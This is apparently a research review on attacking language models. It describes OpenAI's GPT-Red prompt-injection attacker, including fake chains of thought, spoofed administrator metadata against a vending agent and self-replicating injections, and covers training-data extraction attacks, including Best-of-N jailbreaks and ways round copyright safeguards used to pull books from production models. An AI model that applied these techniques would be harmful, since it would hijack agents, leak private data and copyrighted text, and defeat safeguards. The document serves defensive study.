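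The limits on what GPT-Red can edit are realistic, but it has more information than a real attacker would. Someone who plants text in a product review would not normally know what the next customer will ask, and could not read the assistant's private reasoning. GPT-Red's success rates are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast of how often outside attackers will succeed.

GPT-Red queries the defender through a tool. It writes a draft attack to a file and submits it. The software puts the text in the permitted place, runs the defender and returns the result, sometimes with comments from a judge model. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. In tests with an untrained attacker, revising attacks this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

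GPT-Red can also write programs to run its experiments. In one harmless task, the defender had to report the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a script to test five labels that marked the first brand as not part of the message, with five trials of each. Four of the labels made the defender report the second brand every time.

### The self-play loop

In self-play, the attacker and its defenders train at the same time. As a defender learns to resist one attack, GPT-Red has to find another. Each round has seven steps:

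1. The training software chooses a task, the files that go with it and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what it must achieve, such as deleting a folder or sending a secret key to an outside address. It gives GPT-Red the information that the threat model allows.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The software discards the trial runs.
4. The software checks that the attack obeys the rules. A forbidden edit earns a reward of zero.
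5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The software calculates a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models' weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

For an indirect injection, GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and also finishes the user's task. Both can therefore fail in the same round, for example when the defender ignores the attack but doesn't finish the task.

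| What the assistant does | GPT-Red | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the karaoke invitation | Rewarded | Not rewarded |
| Ignores the invitation and summarises the email | Not rewarded | Rewarded |
| Refuses to read any email | Not rewarded | Not rewarded |

If the defender only had to avoid the attack, it could earn full marks by refusing every task.

For jailbreaks, a judge instead scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. The software rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only require a translation or similar change, because the user would learn nothing new from the reply. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

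In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then used many defenders, including models that resisted different kinds of attack. No single attack worked on all of them, so the attacker had to probe each defender for its own weaknesses. To test this, they took an early version of the attacker, trained against nine fixed models, and tried the attacks that had worked on one model against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each target. Training the defenders alongside the attacker also helped, since attackers trained against fixed defenders did well against those defenders but worse against new ones.

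GPT-Red's attacks became more sophisticated during training. Early on, it told the defender to ignore previous instructions. Its later attacks included what the researchers call a fake chain of thought, which is planted text, such as a search result, that imitates the defender's own reasoning. The defender may then treat the attacker's conclusion as its own and act on it. Another research group independently discovered the technique at about the same time.

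### GPT-Red against people and working systems

OpenAI recreated the 2025 indirect injection challenge and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not been trained on any of these scenarios.

Some of this advantage came from the query tool. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human participants when it could not test its attacks. It did much better once it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. The result shows that GPT-Red is very good at finding an attack for a given scenario and goal. Wallace and colleagues do not claim that it is generally better than people, and note that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

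GPT-Red has also attacked Vendy, an AI agent that the company Andon Labs built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation before attacking the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got Vendy to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This is only one system, but it shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on real systems.

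In another test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones but stalled on the hard ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

### GPT-5.6 after training against GPT-Red

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, and had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red for several earlier models. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 on attacks left out of that training.

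| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Held-out indirect injections: the strongest attacks, new datasets and agentic coding | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the 2025 challenge scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| Direct injections with fake chains of thought | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
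| Recorded human attacks from the 2025 challenge | Resisted all of them, after a check found one grading error |

The first row shows the hardest test. The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each type of task and excluded coding agents from this training. GPT-5.6 improved on all of these tests, but nearly half the attacks still succeeded on the one where it did worst. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeeded less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6, down from over 90% on an older GPT-5.

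The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared with GPT-Red's 84%, which is a share of scenarios. A persistent attacker would succeed in more than 4% of scenarios. However, the test excluded the production model's additional safeguards.

GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations, attacks hidden in images, and jailbreaks, so these results are weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists them. The Next Web reports that human testers still find problems that GPT-Red misses.

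### Whether a stronger attacker makes a safer model

Wallace and colleagues hope for a self-reinforcing cycle in which each attacker helps make the next model more robust and each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker. This cycle would improve safety only if several conditions hold.

The attacks must expose real failures. Vendy's price changes were certainly real failures, but some of GPT-Red's successes came from exploiting the grading. In one example, the defender had instructions not to use Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Training on such cases teaches a model more about the test than about security. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous prompts of this kind are a common trick.

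The best evidence that training against a stronger attacker produces a more robust defender comes from a controlled experiment on a smaller GPT-5 model. The researchers trained it against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker with the query tool, or an attacker that learned through self-play. Self-play gave the fastest improvement and the best final resistance to direct injections. The results for GPT-5.6 are weaker evidence of causation because that model differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its training against GPT-Red.

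A model can become harder to attack by doing less, for example by refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI found no sign of this in GPT-5.6 and no loss of general ability. Rewarding the model for finishing the user's task probably helped prevent both.

The most doubtful assumption is that robustness carries over to attackers unlike GPT-Red. Most of the held-out tests changed the scenario but kept the same attacker, or used attacks from related models. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks, which is encouraging, but these dated from 2025 and targeted other models. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks showed that resisting fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness. A better test would give skilled outsiders time to develop new injections against GPT-5.6 itself.

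FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol from outside and found no universal jailbreak, but its test covered harmful requests and the whole system of safeguards, not injections planted in documents. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, so the result cannot be credited to GPT-Red alone.

The cycle must also keep going as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expect a more robust defender to train the next attacker better. But Burzyński and colleagues' work suggests that an attacker learns little from a target that almost never fails. If 0.05% of attempts succeeded, about 97% of groups of 64 attempts would contain no success. OpenAI can reduce the problem by including older, weaker defenders, and GPT-Red's ability to revise its drafts should also help. A curriculum of weakened targets might work too, since OpenAI has the models' weights.

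OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a new form that GPT-Red has since found, in which the injection makes an agent copy the attack into its own emails or files, where another agent might read it. OpenAI has seen this only in simulation, and its examples show one agent copying the text, not the attack spreading from agent to agent. The company has now made self-replication one of GPT-Red's training goals, so that future models can learn to resist it.

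## What counts as memorising and extracting training data

An attacker may want to recover the text that a model was trained on, which can include private messages and copyrighted books. A red team that gets such text out of a model has to show that the model learned it from the training data rather than guessing it or copying it from the prompt. Researchers disagree about how much evidence this takes.

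### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Memorisation means a model's weights encode information about a specific training text. Extraction gets the model to output that text, while membership inference only tests whether the text was in the training data.

Suppose the appliance shop fine-tunes its assistant on old support chats, one of which contains a customer's address.

| What the assistant does | Memorised? | Extracted? | Membership inference |
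|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the address no more probability than it would have without the chat | No | No | Fails, although the chat was in the data |
| Makes the address a million times likelier than similar addresses, but still too unlikely to appear | Yes | No | Can succeed |
| Completes the address when someone types the words before it | Yes | Yes | Should succeed, but a weak test can miss it |
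| Repeats the address after a customer types it | Unknown | No | Gains no evidence from this reply |

Extraction requires memorisation, and memorisation requires the training data to contain the text or a near-copy of it. Neither rule works in reverse.

Whether a model is said to contain copies of its training data matters legally, because a court that decided the model itself was an infringing copy could order its destruction. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that models do not contain bit-for-bit copies of their training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) argues that any text a model can reproduce must be encoded in its weights. Both can be true, because weights can encode a passage without storing it in readable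 form.

### Canaries and exposure

A canary is a secret that a developer plants in the training data to see whether the model memorises it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) added one sentence with a Social Security number to a standard dataset and trained a neural network on it. When they gave the network the start of the sentence, it continued with unrelated words. The network could still have memorised the number, because training can make a secret more likely without making it the most likely continuation.

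The researchers therefore ranked the planted secret against every other secret of the same format, according to the probability the model gave each one. They called the resulting measure exposure:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

Here |R| is the number of possible secrets. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a planted number that ranks first has an exposure of 29.9, and one that ranks thousandth has an exposure of 19.9. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) describes exposure as how much the model reduces the uncertainty of guessing the secret. An attacker who guessed numbers in the order the model ranks them would find the thousandth-ranked number after 1,000 guesses, whereas random guessing would take about 500 million on average.

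If the developer picks the secret at random and training leaves no trace of it, its rank is random. The chance of an exposure of at least x is then 2^(−x), so an exposure of 10 would arise by luck about one time in a thousand. Exposure can therefore reveal slight memorisation that never appears in the model's output. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it for this purpose, but cautions that the values depend on the set of alternatives. For example, a secret that ranks first among only 1,000 candidates has an exposure of about 10.

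*The Secret Sharer* tested systems including Google's Smart Compose, a production model trained on billions of sequences. Only someone who controls the training data can run such a test, and it measures how the model memorises planted secrets, which may differ from how it memorises real ones.

Researchers still use canaries to study what makes a secret recoverable. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, then prompted each model with the words that came before each secret. In a separate run on Gemma 2 2B, they varied how often the same 50 secrets appeared in the data. The model produced none of the secrets when they appeared once, 36% when they appeared five times and 98% when they appeared 50 times.

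They also tested differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. They extracted no secrets in 9,600 trials, but Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on a test of logical inference fell from 79% to 47%.

### The 50-token test

Exposure is hard to apply to real training text, which does not come with a list of equally plausible alternatives. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler definition. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token string p followed by s, and the model, when given p, outputs s using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

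In the standard test, the tester takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it outputs the next 50 exactly. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. It works best on base models, because a model trained as an assistant tends to reply to a passage instead of continuing it.

Fifty tokens was about 25 words in the dataset that Carlini and colleagues used. Even at this length, some matches did not come from memorisation. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-Neo, which was trained on the dataset, and to a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on different data. GPT-Neo completed 40% of the passages and GPT-2 6%. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The researchers deliberately included a lot of duplicated text in the sample, so 40% is not an estimate for the whole dataset.

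A model may have memorised a text even if it fails the test. With a larger model, the share of successful completions rose from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450. These models are now old, but a tester may still choose the wrong prompt and miss memorised text. The test also assumes that the tester already has the training text, whereas an attacker looking for an unknown address rarely has the exact 50 tokens that precede it.

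### The probability of extracting a passage

Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model is quite likely to produce. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, greedy decoding with Pythia 12B, an open-weight model, reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from the suffix and never returned to it. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step instead gave a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, so a user could expect to see it after about six attempts.

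Probabilistic extraction measures this chance directly. If z₁ to z₅₀ are the prefix and z₅₁ to z₁₀₀ are the suffix, the probability of generating the suffix exactly is

p_z = P(z₅₁ | z₁, …, z₅₀) × P(z₅₂ | z₁, …, z₅₁) × … × P(z₁₀₀ | z₁, …, z₉₉)

The tester can find p_z by running the model once on the whole passage and reading off the probability it gave to each correct token, rather than generating thousands of replies.

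Differences in per-token probability compound over a 50-token suffix. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is the single value that would give the same product if every token had it. If that mean is 0.9, the suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, compared with 0.29⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷, if it is 0.29.

The formula used earlier for repeated jailbreak attempts also gives the number of queries, n, needed to extract a passage with probability p:

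n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

The attempts are safe to treat as independent because each uses the same prompt and has the same chance of success. A suffix with a probability of 0.005 takes roughly 600 attempts to extract with 95% probability, and one with a probability of 10⁻²⁷ takes about 3 × 10²⁷.

In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or an average of about 0.87 per token. A passage from *The Great Gatsby* easily met this cut-off on every Llama 1 model tested, with a probability of 35% on the 30-billion-weight version. The cut-off was deliberately cautious, but a fixed number doesn't show how probable the passage would have been if the model had never seen it.

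### The dispute over verbatim output

Some researchers overcount by accepting very short matches. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) for this. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned three leading models, gave them plot summaries of passages from books and asked 100 times for each passage in the author's style. It then counted every run of five or more words that also appeared in the book. Together, the matches covered as much as 85% to 90% of a book.

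Five ordinary words in a row can easily match by chance, especially over 100 attempts per passage. The summaries also contained names, events and some of the original wording. The researchers discarded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from words scattered through the summary. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, measured coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output matched its own passage for more than 20 words in a row.

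Cooper accepts that some of the other outputs reproduced hundreds of consecutive words, which neither luck nor the summaries can explain. The models had therefore memorised parts of some books, but the coverage figures do not show how much they memorised. Cooper recommends keeping the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words of ordinary prose, and running the same procedure on books published after the model was trained.

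*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) and Morris and colleagues (2025) argue that extracting even a long matching passage is unreliable evidence of memorisation, because a model can reproduce text that was missing from its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, reply that neither paper removed near-copies of training text from the material it treated as unseen. If a developer deletes one copy of the US Constitution from the training data, for example, the model can still learn its wording from the many documents that quote it.

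This reply works if the question is whether the model memorised certain words. It is less useful to an author trying to prove that a developer used a particular file, because the model could have learned the same words from a quotation or another copy.

### Comparison with text the model cannot have seen

Cooper and colleagues propose to settle such cases with a matched comparison. The tester collects control texts that match the suspected training text in kind, format and length but that the model cannot have seen, such as articles written after training ended. The tester then scores the suspected text and the controls in the same way, for instance by the probability of a 50-token suffix.

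With N controls, the conformal p-value of a text s is

p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

A small value means that hardly any unseen text scores as well as s. To turn this into a decision, the tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, α, before looking at the scores. The threshold rule is then:

K = α(N + 1), rounded down

τ = the Kth-highest control score

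Claim that the model memorised s only if score(s) > τ

This is the same as requiring p̂(s) to be no greater than α. Suppose there are 99 controls and α is 2%, so K is 2. If one control scores at least as high as s, the p-value is 2/100 and the tester can claim memorisation. If two controls do, the p-value is 3/100, which is too high to support that claim.

The rule works because an unseen text chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores. Its chance of landing in the top K is therefore at most K/(N + 1). The number of controls also limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, even a text that ranks above all of them has a p-value of 1/100, so the tester cannot claim a false-positive rate below 1%.

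The guarantee covers one text at a time. Testing 5,000 unseen texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1% should produce about five false claims of memorisation. The guarantee also depends on how well the controls match the suspected text. If the controls are naturally harder to predict, the threshold will be too low. If the model has seen some of the controls, the threshold may be too high, and the test will miss real memorisation. A text that falls below the threshold may still be memorised.

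### Results on Wikipedia and books

Cooper and colleagues tried the test on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data with 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it.

| Length of suffix | Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | False-positive floor | Threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate | Estimated share memorised at that threshold |
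|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the same test flags text the model has not seen. For 10-token suffixes, it is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate (1.84/7.54). A study of training text alone would therefore have overstated memorisation substantially, though the floor does not identify which matches are false.

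The last two columns use the exact probability of each suffix under sampling instead of greedy decoding. The final column subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the threshold. Unseen text often has predictable 10-token suffixes, so a training passage's suffix must be almost certain to appear before it can be distinguished from unseen text. Unseen 50-token suffixes are so improbable that a probability of one in 100,000 is enough to make that distinction. The 50-token test therefore detects more memorisation, even though the model reproduces far fewer of the passages.

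A few bad control passages can distort the result. Twelve of the 5,000 supposedly unseen passages contained older text. At the strictest possible setting, removing them raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06%.

For books, the researchers used a related method that does not guarantee a false-positive rate. They paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after the model's training. They removed quotations from older works, such as Poe's "The Raven", and used the highest-scoring passage left in the later book as the threshold.

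The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, so the most predictable unseen passages had average token probabilities of only about 0.29 to 0.38. By this measure, the earlier cut-off of 0.1% was extremely strict. Even with these lower thresholds, a book in the training data was not necessarily memorised, and only one passage from Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* exceeded its threshold. These results are more tentative than those for Wikipedia, because each threshold depends on one passage in one book, and an author's next novel may be more or less predictable than the last.

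### Membership tests and their limits

Cooper and colleagues point out that their conformal test is a form of membership inference, because it starts by assuming that the text was not in the training data. The test compares many texts on one model, unlike the strongest earlier attacks. One of these, LiRA, compares one text across many models. It trains reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles.

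LiRA controls for how predictable the particular text is, but it requires training hundreds of reference models, which is impractical for large language models. Even with 256 reference models, ranking the scores alone cannot establish a false-positive rate below about 0.4%. LiRA estimates lower rates by fitting a bell curve to the scores, so their accuracy depends on how well the curve fits.

Detecting that a secret was in the training data is also different from predicting whether an attacker can extract it. Noor and colleagues measured how well a recent membership test separated the canaries their models output from those they did not. The test scored 0.544 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while exposure scored 0.689. In some of their other experiments, the same kind of test scored above 0.96 at recognising training data.

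That contrast overstates the gap somewhat, because the high scores came from models trained with different settings. On the models used for the extraction comparison, the membership test scored only 0.51 to 0.74 at detecting whether text was in the training data. On Gemma 3 1B it was barely better than chance overall, yet the model output 62% of the secrets that had appeared 50 times. A developer who wants to know whether customers' addresses can leak should try to extract them as well as run a membership test.

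### Three difficult cases

A model's output alone does not prove that it memorised a text, because it may be copying the text from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues asked the assistant version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the newer ones. Early definitions of extraction could not easily exclude this kind of copying without a special rule. Comparing training passages with matched controls needs no such rule, because the model repeats the controls just as often. This prompt therefore gives no evidence of memorisation, though the model may still have memorised some of the passages.

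Memorisation is harder to establish for famous quotations. One published method uses GCG to search for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt has fewer tokens than the text. When Cooper and colleagues used a version of this method on Llama 2 13B, a 14-token prompt produced the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line about missing every shot you don't take. But a 22-token prompt also produced a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

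The Brunson prompt contained several words from the remark, so a version of the method that penalised such overlap might have rejected it. The comparison also covers only one pair of quotations. It shows that a short prompt is not sufficient evidence of memorisation, but the model may still have memorised Gretzky's line. Testing whether it had would require many unseen quotations of similar length and style.

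The third case is text that a model has memorised but will almost never produce by ordinary sampling. A passage with a probability slightly above 10⁻²¹ can exceed the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, but extracting it with 95% probability would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text "extractably memorised" only if it exceeds the matched threshold and a stated procedure is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries, 12.3% of the novel qualifies, although 68.5% of it shows evidence of memorisation.

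Such a limit applies only to the particular prompt and decoding method. A search that followed many likely continuations at once recovered some passages of the novel using about as much computation as 20 ordinary samples. Random sampling would probably not have produced some of these passages in 100,000 attempts.

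## Attacks that extract training data

An outside attacker usually has to get a model to output memorised text without knowing what that text is, then distinguish it from text the model made up. The first extraction attack on a large language model did this by generating a lot of text and filtering it.

### Generating and filtering text from GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages. Many researchers then believed that a model memorised little if it predicted new text almost as well as its training text, as GPT-2 did. The attack needed only black-box access with token probabilities, and it had four steps:

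1. The researchers generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens in each of three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and from prompts of 5 to 10 tokens taken from web pages.
2. They ranked the samples by six measures of how likely each was to be memorised.
3. For each of the 18 combinations, they removed near-duplicates and picked 100 of the 1,000 highest-ranked samples.
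4. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI checked the samples against the training data.

Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 contained memorised text.

The ranking mattered most. An obvious measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

But a model can also easily predict the numbers from 1 to 100, or one sentence repeated twenty times. When the researchers ranked samples from an empty prompt by perplexity alone, only 9% of the top-ranked samples were memorised text. Comparing perplexity with how far ordinary compression software could shrink the text raised this share to 59%, and to 67% for samples that began with web text. Repetitive text shrinks a lot, while a string of random characters hardly shrinks at all, so a model that easily predicts such a string has probably seen it before.

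The memorised text included news headlines, software licences and 32 samples with contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of it came from a single web page. GPT-2 is now an old model, but later attacks still generate text first and then identify which parts are probably training data.

### The divergence attack on ChatGPT

The GPT-2 study had greatly understated how much an attacker could recover, because people had to check the results by hand. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar attack on models with public training data, so a program could check every output. A billion tokens of output from each model contained from several hundred thousand to several million different 50-token strings from the training data. With far more output from GPT-Neo 6B, short random prompts recovered about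 35% of the passages the model was known to complete when given the exact preceding text.

The same attack barely worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Given a fragment of a web page, the model tended to offer help instead of continuing the text. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to copied 50-token sequences, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that continued its prompts.

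The researchers stopped this behavior by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. After up to several hundred repetitions, the model "diverged" and began producing text like a base model's. Most of it was nonsense, but a small part was training data, which the researchers identified by matching the output against nine terabytes of public web text. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included personal information about dozens of people.

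Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other production model they tried. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. Gemini 2.5 Flash did diverge when the researchers disguised the instruction, but they did not try to recover training data from it. In an earlier test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 44% of replies diverged, but only 0.35% of the resulting tokens were copied training text. This particular attack now extracts little training data, but that does not show that newer models have memorised less, because a developer can train a model to keep repeating a word without removing any memorised text.

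### Books in open-weight models

The divergence attack does not target particular text. Average extraction rates are also a poor guide for an author who wants to know how much of a particular book can be extracted. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They calculated the probability of extracting a 50-token passage at every tenth character of each book, then measured what share of the book fell inside at least one passage above a chosen probability.

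The three models below all had both books in their training data. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, probability at least 1% | Same book, probability at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, probability at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

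Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection that contained these books, but it had memorised a few books almost whole, including George Orwell's *1984*.

The test behind these figures supplies the real text before each passage, so they do not show that someone could get the whole novel from the model. The researchers therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter* from its first few words. Their software searched for the most probable continuation, 50 tokens at a time, and fed the output back in as the next prompt. When the output stopped at the end of a chapter, the software inserted the next chapter heading. The result was nearly identical to the book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case. The method also relied on control over how the software chose each token,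 which users of a closed model do not have.

### Books from production models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether customers could extract books through ordinary APIs. In August and September 2025, they used a two-phase procedure to try to extract 13 books from four models.

In the first phase, they gave the model the start of a book's opening passage and told it to continue word for word. If it refused, they used Best-of-N, which resends randomly altered versions of an instruction until one works. They went on to the second phase if the model's output matched at least 60% of the rest of the opening passage in a single unbroken stretch. In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused, announced the end of the book or reached a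 limit on queries.

To score the output, a program found runs of words that matched the book, joined those separated by small differences and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. It then divided the number of remaining words by the length of the book. This test is far stricter than counting short phrases. For example, GPT-4.1 scored zero when it wrote a scene with the characters and plot of *A Game of Thrones* but in different words.

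The table gives the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

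Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books: this one, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of the models passed the first phase.

Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, but this also meant giving it more of the real text. Even 4.0% of the novel is about 3,200 words.

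The companies' safeguards interrupted some runs. Gemini's API sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, and Claude refused some requests for long replies. The researchers got past both safeguards by changing the settings and using shorter replies. They informed the companies in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since released newer models, which these 2025 results do not measure.

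### Extraction after fine-tuning

An attacker may not need any text from a book to extract it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used the fine-tuning services that companies offer to customers. They divided novels by Haruki Murakami into excerpts, had a model summarise the plot of each, and fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the original text. They then gave the models plot summaries of books by other authors, which were not in the fine-tuning data.

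The reported coverage of up to 85% to 90% of a book includes the five-word matches that Cooper objected to. When models trained on Murakami were tested on other authors' books, matches of five to nine words made up about 77% of the words counted, and matches of at least 50 words made up under 6%. But in GPT-4o's output, matching passages of at least 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never matched more than 26 consecutive words of any test book.

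A model fine-tuned on Murakami must have learned the wording of *Coraline* in pretraining, since Murakami's books don't contain it, and kept it through the later training that stopped it from reciting books. To see whether learning the task was enough to make a model reproduce memorised text, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other fine-tuning data and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's, but machine-written stories produced almost no long matches. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reactivates memorised text when it uses material like that in the pretraining data. However, the comparison used only one test book, and the machine-written stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style, so it does not establish exactly which property of the novels matters.

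More direct evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released the model both before and after training it as an assistant. By the same five-word measure, the base model reproduced up to 92% of a book, including one run of 2,680 words. The assistant version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, which rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Training the model as an assistant had therefore hidden much of the memorised text without removing it. The fine-tuned model still reproduced less than the base model, so some text may have been lost, or this kind of fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out.

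A model's refusal to recite a text is therefore weak evidence that the text is gone from its weights. A company that sells fine-tuning should test models again after customers have fine-tuned them.

### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues (2022) found that the share of text a model reproduces rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of times the text appears in the training data, and of the prompt's length. Going from 10 copies of a passage to 100 therefore raises the share about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

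Other studies also extracted more text from larger models and with longer prompts. With the same amount of output, Nasr and colleagues recovered about 630,000 different 50-token strings from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 and 2.9 million from the 65-billion-parameter version. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Repetition probably explains much of why models reproduce more of some books than others. People quote popular books all over the web, and Liu and colleagues found that the more ratings a book had on Goodreads, the more of it their models tended to reproduce.

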